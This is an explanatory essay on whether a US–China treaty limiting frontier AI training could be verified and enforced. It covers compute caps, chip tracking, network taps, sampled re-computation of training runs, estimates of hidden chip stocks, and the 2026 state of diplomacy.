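# Whether an International AI Treaty Could Be Verified and Enforced

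## What a treaty would limit and what would have to be checked

An international AI treaty would commit states to limiting how they develop advanced AI. They might agree not to build some systems, to build them more slowly, or to build them only after certain tests. Most proposals focus on the United States and China, where most work on frontier models (the most capable at a given time) takes place. As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI.

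As in arms control, the main difficulty is that a state that keeps to a limit gives up some progress, and if its rival secretly breaks the limit, it also loses its position, possibly for good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one held the rest of the world to the same limit, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, but they show why a limit would have to be mutual and why each side would want proof that the other was keeping it.

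Verification means finding out, with a stated level of confidence, whether a party is keeping the rules. Enforcement is what the other parties do to deter, stop or punish a violation. Either can fail on its own. Inspectors might catch a violation that nobody is willing to act on, and severe penalties are of little use if no one can tell when to apply them. A violator's breakout time is the time it needs, once it starts to cheat, to gain a dangerous or decisive capability. The other parties have to detect the violation and respond within that time.

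### Why most proposals regulate chips

Building an AI model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Data and algorithms are information, so they can be copied and sent abroad without customs detecting it, but chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating AI through hardware on this difference.

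"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper, lists four properties of compute that matter to a regulator. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip out of someone's hands, which it can hardly do with an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because people can measure, report and check it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits.

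That was in February 2024, and the supply chain has probably changed most since. China is trying to build its own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips that US licences allowed them to buy "as they try to build out their own chip stack", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought them "probably many years behind", though he was defending US chip policy at the time. For a treaty, the quality of Chinese chips may matter less than where they are made. Inspectors can estimate imports from foreign suppliers' records, but they would have to count Chinese-made chips in China, with China's permission. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling compute.

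Excludability has also weakened, because customers can rent chips remotely. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice.

Inspectors can still count chips fairly easily once they know where the chips are, but how much a given count matters has become less certain. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute each year, so a limit set as a number of computing operations becomes looser over time unless someone lowers it. Some specialised models may also be dangerous despite using little compute, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged from the start.

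Detectability is harder to judge in general. It depends on how much hardware the forbidden activity needs.

### How much hardware a violation takes

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, and analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak in the number format most common in training. A well-run job gets perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. Over a year, or about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, that comes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP per chip. The number of chips needed for a run of C FLOP lasting t seconds is therefore

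N = C ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × t)

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. As a rule of thumb, the rest of the server, the network and the cooling draw roughly as much again, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An efficient site would use less.

| Size of run | H100s, if it takes three months | Power for that site | H100s, if it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 | about 45 megawatts | about 8,000 |
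| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | about 450 kilowatts | about 80 |
| 10²² FLOP | about 3 | about 4.5 kilowatts | 1 |

A 45-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as 35,000 average American homes and needs a large grid connection. A 450-kilowatt load could be mistaken for that of a large office building, and three chips fit inside one server.

The lower the limit, the smaller the site that inspectors must be able to find. A violator can shrink the site further by spreading the run over a year, but this gives inspectors more time to find it. Chips newer than the H100 each do more work, so a violator would need fewer of them.

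### Four kinds of rule

A cap on training compute is the simplest rule to write down. The report by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty built around one. Researchers at the institute, a non-profit, think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development until someone knows how to make it safe. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

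These limits are low. By the same report's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would ban repeating training runs that companies had finished by 2025. The reasoning is that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and that training methods will keep improving. The parties could change the limits later.

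To check a cap of this kind, inspectors have to establish that declared chips, those a party has reported, are being used as declared, and that there are not enough undeclared chips to matter. Under the draft, the first task means telling the running of old models from the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. That argument holds at the frontier but is much weaker for a run just over their own limit, which by the arithmetic above needs a few hundred chips. Perhaps for this reason, the draft would have states locate existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory, rather than rely on spotting large data centres. Inspectors would also need some training history for each model, because a developer can continue training an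 old model, and a rule that counted only the latest job would miss most of the total.

A cap on compute for AI research would limit the experiments through which developers discover better methods, which a training cap does not cover. Inspectors would learn little from the size of any single job. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and may use a tenth of them for research. That tenth provides about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which the company can split into thousands of experiments, each too small to attract notice. Inspectors would have to establish what the other 90,000 chips are doing, and so judge the purpose of the work as well as its amount. Purpose is hard to judge because much current training consists of a model producing answers for a program to grade, which, to someone monitoring the hardware, can look very much like a model answering customers.

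The draft treaty also restricts by law research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, regardless of how much compute it uses. Some of this research happens on whiteboards, so the draft relies more on interviews and whistleblowers to check it, and less on hardware.

Under a waiting period, a developer must wait a set time after finishing a new model before using it in AI research, so that outsiders can examine it before it helps build its successor. Inspectors would need to know when the developer finished the model, whether it is enough of an advance for the rule to apply, and whether anyone used it for research during the wait. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and a few servers might be enough for a research team, so inspectors could learn almost nothing about such use from power lines or chip counts. They would need records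 from inside the company showing who used the model and for what.

On the other hand, cheats have less to gain from breaking a waiting period than a long-term cap. Breaking a two-month wait gives them at most a two-month head start, while the gain from breaking a cap meant to last for years grows every month. This advantage of a waiting period shrinks if AI is greatly speeding up AI research, because a two-month lead is then worth more.

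If a treaty required safety tests before training or release, a developer would have to show that it had done something, which is easier than showing that nothing has happened. Inspectors would check that the tests took place, that the results are genuine, and that the released model is the one that was tested. It would be harder to establish that the tests revealed everything the model can do. The larger gap is that tests before release would not cover models kept for internal use, including those from covert projects that a state hides in breach of the agreement. Requiring tests before training would cover more, but inspectors would have to know about every large training run before it began, which would again require them to look for chips.

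### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have discussed testing but have disclosed no discussion of a cap. Some of the pressure for stronger measures has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

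That September the two governments opened a new dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations. The negotiators held its first round during their meetings in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, were to hold the next round by the end of November. Days after the first round, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

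The American statement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Readers who know the technical literature may misread the American term, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments were not negotiating about superintelligence in the draft treaty's sense.

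An incident channel involves no inspection, since each side decides what to report. Even its basic terms seem to have been undecided when the governments announced it. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary, suggested that the November round should settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so. Asked whether the bilateral talks would be a sufficient framework for AI governance, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The draft treaty would instead put an executive council of the United States and China in charge, at least at first.

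*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Of the four kinds of rule, this is closest to safety tests, but exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to run a test.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only new joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving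 AI. Trump spoke to NBC of "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Only the American account includes the military pledge, and neither government's account includes limits on training models or a way for one side to check on the other.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. A conversation between the two presidents in Shenzhen would not by itself count as the meeting that He and Bessent were supposed to hold.

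The United States and China are in open dispute over the hardware that most proposals would have them count together. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, and they did not resolve the dispute there. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

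## The case that compliance can be checked

People who think an AI treaty could be verified usually argue that, even if inspectors missed some things, a state could hardly do much forbidden work without leaving evidence somewhere, and that enough different kinds of evidence would make cheating not worth the risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, sets out this case in detail and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to show that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses.

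Each task can fail in two ways. A developer might lie about a job, or describe it honestly and hope nobody notices it breaks a rule. It might also hide work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or in one that they do not. Inspectors have to cover all four possibilities, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the one they are least likely to catch.

Baker and colleagues make their case only for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A run just over the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty needs only a few hundred, well below that range.

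### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each one, if states built it fully, could in principle cover both tasks by itself.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which code, data and model the chip ran | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and such features have a poor security record |
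| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fit the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Measurements are imprecise, so small jobs can go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
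| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans, without the other state's consent | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Stacking layers helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). But nobody has measured the real chances, and some layers would probably fail together. For instance, a small, loyal and closely watched team might defeat all three of the layers that depend on people.

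On the other hand, a violator usually needs more people to get round the technical layers, and any of them might talk. Even an ordinary AI project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people might still run the organisations and build and maintain the data centres.

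In an earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sorted ten methods by how much cooperation each one needs. They called the survey an initial step.

Five of the ten methods don't require the suspected state's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. Whistleblowing is also one of the six RAND layers, and the other four methods are most useful for finding undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade each of them. For example, a state can disguise a site or its power use, or make its own chips so that none pass through customs.

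States can evade satellite imaging and financial audits, so Baker and colleagues treat them only as supplements to their six layers. But they point out that evasion creates new witnesses. For example, a state that built a data centre under water would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how.

Three more methods need the suspected state to grant access. Inspectors would visit data centres to see how large they are, chip factories to see how many chips they make, and AI developers to interview staff and read records. The last two methods need special chips, one kind that reports its location and another that reports unauthorised use. Wasil and colleagues do not separately list network taps or repeating a developer's work on trusted machines, both of which are central to the newer proposals.

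### Checking one training run

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 32,000 H100s three months. Inspectors want to confirm the declaration without seeing the model, the data or the code.

The developer first keeps its code, the training data in the order of use, and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training ("checkpoints"). For each file it computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer gives inspectors only the hashes. These reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they let inspectors detect whether the developer later swaps in different files.

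During the run, network taps record traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would send the inspectors hashes of everything that passes, while the developer would store the data. A forbidden job could still run inside the building, but the developer would struggle to get the results out through the cables unnoticed.

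That design is meant for data centres that answer customers' requests. In training, most of the traffic passes between chips and never leaves the building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that inspectors could either seal off the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its internal networks. Those networks carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to record random samples. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the same institute had earlier explored using network equipment to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Large training runs usually need much faster exchange than serving customers does, so such a limit could hinder training while still allowing a data centre to serve customers.

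After the developer has committed to its records, the inspectors choose random segments of the run, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the code to a small trusted cluster. The inspectors provide and guard the cluster's machines, and the developer controls what information leaves it. The cluster repeats the segment and compares its result with the next checkpoint. In the simplest version, the inspectors receive only a pass or a fail.

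Re-computation cannot reveal a job that the developer never declared, so the inspectors also need a record of the chips' power use. They use meters in the data centre to estimate how much computing the chips did and compare it with the declared total. According to Baker and colleagues, undeclared work could make the declared job seem oddly slow, make the chips use more power than that job needs, or produce a detailed power pattern that does not fit it.

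### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments are false, a single random check misses them with probability 1 − f. The chance that k checks catch at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks will catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues apply the same formula to traffic records, where 3,200 checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3 ÷ f checks, where f is the fraction of items that are false.

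The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than k, so checking requires little computing. If the developer divides its run into 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the computing. About 300 H100s could do that in a month, by the arithmetic used above for the size of training runs.

The treaty's compute thresholds determine how small a fraction f of false segments inspectors must be able to detect. One per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. To catch a hidden job of 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks, because only 0.01% of the segments would be false. Unless the developer saved many more, shorter segments, the inspectors would have to repeat a large part of the run.

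The formula assumes that the developer can neither predict which segments the inspectors will choose nor change its records afterwards. Random selection and hashes can probably ensure this. It also assumes that the inspectors will recognise a false segment when they check it, which is much harder to guarantee. If they recognise only half of them, the chance that 300 checks will find one falls from 95% to 78%. If the developer has found a way to make false segments pass, doing more checks will not help.

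An honest repeat of a training run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them and large systems do not always add them in the same order. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, says that exact replay is difficult in systems tuned for speed and that cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Inspectors may therefore have to accept near matches, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fabricate plausible records of training it never did, and they list tests to detect such records among the open research problems.

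Cankaya points to Verde, a system that runs operations in a fixed order so that several kinds of Nvidia chip produce identical results when running a language model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that saves intermediate results during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that a customer can choose part of the training to be repeated. But the repeat runs inside a protected area of a chip, so the customer has to trust that chip.

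Inspectors may not need near-certainty. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, in which cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

A state that wants to cheat undetected has to get past every check, since inspectors need to catch it only once. But a check might also fail because of a software bug or a faulty chip. Cankaya would treat a missing file or a wrong hash as an outright failure, and a result that does not reproduce as grounds for investigation. The parties would have to agree beforehand how such an investigation works, or a cheating state could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

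### Chips that report on themselves

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. The simplest kind reports location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres from the server. Delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. This works only if the key stays inside the chip.

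Location reports could show that chips have not gone to an undeclared site, but they do not show what the chips are doing. To show that, a chip could keep signed records of the code and data it runs. It would need secure boot, which allows only approved system software to start, so that its owner could not simply turn off the records. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's data. Some designs would also disable a chip used to break the rules.

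Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Options include location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the chips before inspectors arrive.

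In November 2026 Congress was considering its annual defence bill, with the final text expected in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had said it was developing optional monitoring software that could show customers where their chips were, though a state hiding treaty violations would presumably not install it.

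Even a mandatory version would not give the two countries a shared system, because it would cover American chips abroad but not Chinese-made chips or American chips at home. China would also have to believe that the United States had not built hidden functions into the chips, and the United States would have to believe that their Chinese owners had not altered them. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip's circuits during manufacture without adding any parts, so that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the change. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

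Optimists respond by proposing to monitor AI chips with separate devices and leave the chips themselves unchanged. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states agree on one simple, open design for the taps and sensors, watch the devices being made, and take random samples apart. Unlike an AI chip, such a device does not have to be fast, so its designers can put security first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which a second processor shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, records what the chip does, and erases its own secrets if anyone breaks in.

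Cankaya doubts that rivals can jointly trust any complex processor and proposes that each side use its own. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light leaving the inspectors' tap, so the developer sees exactly what the inspectors receive. The developer then recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The two states would need to jointly inspect only simple optical parts. This seems better than asking them to trust the same chip, but it makes physical security more important, and someone still has to ensure that no cable bypasses the tap.

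### What engineers have built

Some of the parts a verification system would need are already in use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its Frankfurt network, according to Cankaya. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run private safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. No government was trying to defeat the system in either case.

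Two companies are trying to combine such parts into a system closer to what a treaty would need. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a re-computation pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with a method for checking a model's outputs when repeated runs differ slightly. Amodo has not announced results from it. The company has also run early experiments on memory wipes, in which inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back to confirm that there was no room for anything else.

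The startup Lucid Computing is testing how well such a system withstands attack. Its first setup puts monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, inside a working research cluster. The equipment is meant to establish where the chips are, how their owner is using them and which model is loaded on them. A government-funded research institute will try to defeat the system with tests that Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid wrote this at the start of the 18-month project, before it had any results.

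Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be useful, but the same error on a 10²⁶ FLOP run could conceal 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors would have to rule that out with taps and re-computation. The testbed also has only 16 chips, about one two-thousandth of the number in that run. Lucid calls scaling up to 100,000 chips unsolved and describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

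Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the algorithms have advanced well, but that work on securing the re-computation servers, installing taps reliably and guarding the sites is behind schedule. When Amodo made the assessment, nobody had begun to test a re-computation system by attacking it.

### How soon it could work

*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, the same month as the RAND paper, sounds more hopeful. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, for instance that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses.

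Some of their "many agreements" are much easier to check than a limit on training. They rate agreements to pool resources for a shared project as verifiable today. For rules on what data centres compute, including a training cap, they answer "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. That effort would include fitting data centres with special monitoring hardware and building at least one data centre that both sides can verify.

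Baker and colleagues are more guarded in tone, but the two papers disagree little about what inspectors could do now. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research progresses substantially. Both papers expect technical verification of large-scale computing to become possible, and in both that depends on work that governments had barely begun to fund. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and expected a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

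If the United States and China agreed on a cap on AI training in 2026, they would have to rely at first on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, while inspectors counted chips at known sites. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that depend on people the quickest to set up, but cannot say how reliable those methods would be.

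## The case that a state could cheat or would refuse inspection

Sceptics usually begin by pointing out that inspectors who count chips at known sites learn nothing about chips kept elsewhere. They add that a cheating state will need fewer chips each year, and that a state with secrets to protect may not let inspectors in at all.

### Hidden chips

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power China could hide is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a treaty. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and in the open. *AI 2040* recommends this "Plan A" but does not predict that anyone will adopt it. China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. About half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the covert project has about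 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined.

The authors conclude that the covert project would progress slowly, because compute drives progress and the project would have little of it. In their wider estimate, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently, they are 80% confident that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, puts the untraced share at 1.5% in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports the group's calculation that a project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

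As shares of the world total these are small, but in absolute terms they are large. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for training, the hidden stocks could do this much:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 3.5 hours | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.4 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
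| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 15 minutes | 9 × 10²⁷ |

Even the smallest hidden stock of chips would exceed the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in an afternoon. With 500,000 chips, a state could do 1,600 times as much computation as the cap allows in three months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The 500,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. They might do more, since Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses a figure for computation per chip about three times as high as the one used here.

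On the other hand, the 100 million chips doing declared research could match the covert project's three months of work in about 11 hours. Whether the project is dangerous therefore depends partly on which outcome one fears. China's chance of overtaking everyone else depends on its share of compute, and half a per cent of the research total looks far too small if the others continue their research. But the risk that somebody will build an AI that nobody can control depends on the absolute amount of compute, so it helps little that other countries have more chips.

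How much a state needs in order to cheat successfully also depends on the treaty. A cheater could get ahead of the other parties with far less under a halt than under Plan A, because under Plan A the parties keep raising the permitted level of capability. The reassuring estimate is for Plan A, and I would not apply it to a halt.

There is some reason to doubt that a covert project would progress slowly, even under Plan A. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Senate testimony by former National Security Council official David Feith, cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, so the hidden 500,000 would be a quarter of what Chinese companies had when they were perhaps six months behind the American frontier. Those companies could learn from foreign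 research and models, but so could a covert project under Plan A, which makes all AI research public. To address this, Plan A would limit progress in algorithms, which a covert project can copy, and advance AI mainly by adding hardware, which a covert project cannot copy.

The estimate also depends on how accurately outsiders can count chips. The estimated number of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a gap more than twice the size of the covert project. Beijing may know about the smuggled chips, and inspectors inside Chinese data centres might find most of them. But Plan A would trace many older chips through sellers' records, and smuggling on this scale shows that those records can be badly incomplete.

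Chips made in China do not appear in those records. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. A B300 does very roughly two and a half times the training work of an H100, so the gap between the low and high figures is about 250,000 H100-equivalents for one company in one year. Alexander thinks new chips would be easy to control because only a few factories can make them. Feith mentions dozens of plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, though they may not all make AI processors.

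Supporters of a treaty can reply that, on either figure, Huawei's output is only 1–2% of American production. A treaty reached soon would leave fewer Chinese chips uncounted than one reached after several years of expanding production. Hidden chips also need power and staff. By the earlier rule of thumb, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, although newer chips would need less for the same work.

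### Needing fewer chips each year

Even a perfect count becomes less useful as algorithms improve. By a common estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year before AI did much of the research. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a cheating state could train it in three months with about 320 H100s instead of 32,000.

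The rate may now be higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors.

Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Feith accuses Chinese labs of doing this to American models at scale. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a cheat could use distillation to match them with little compute, though it would need other methods to surpass them.

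Some training can also be spread across many locations. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained further on computers contributed from around the world. The model learned from its own graded answers, a method that suits scattered machines because most of them can work separately for long periods. Training a frontier model from scratch this way would be much harder, though Harack and colleagues assumed it was possible.

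Spreading a training run across many sites removes the conspicuous building and the large power connection, but the cheater still needs at least as many chips. The tactic therefore hides a run better from satellites than from a chip inventory. Daley treats it as a problem of accounting and attribution, because if a developer divides a run among several firms or countries, inspectors have to work out that the parts belong together before they can compare the total with the limit.

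Better algorithms are the more serious problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheating state has to hide. Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes that once people can train a dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, "trustless deals become impossible". He therefore wants the parties to get what they need from the deal before then.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the parties respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the compute limits and by restricting the research itself. Lowering the limits is simple but soon becomes intrusive. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² within roughly four years to hold capabilities where they were. About three H100s could do that much computation in three months, so inspectors would have to supervise many university departments and small companies.

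Restricting research could slow the improvement that makes lower compute limits necessary. Some of this research needs large experiments, which a compute limit would already reduce. For the rest, governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. Alexander thinks that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. A covert project would also ignore the restrictions, although it would have fewer outside discoveries to borrow. Lowering the limit and restricting research could together probably keep a cap useful for some years, but they seem unlikely to do so indefinitely.

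### What inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) starts from a puzzle in political science. Rivals who both build weapons often end up no safer than if neither had, and poorer, so one might expect them to agree on limits more often. Coe and Vaynman think monitoring is the main obstacle. A state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a crisis or a war. An agreement is possible only if, for each side,

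access needed to reassure the rival ≤ access the state can safely give

They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The problem is smaller when outsiders can see a weapon and tell it apart from civilian equipment. Daley recounts Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. AI data centres fall somewhere between the two, because they are large but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and the armed forces. An inspector checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

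Inspecting AI carries a risk that locating missile silos does not, because an inspector who learns a training method can take it home. The country with the better methods therefore has more to lose from mutual inspection.

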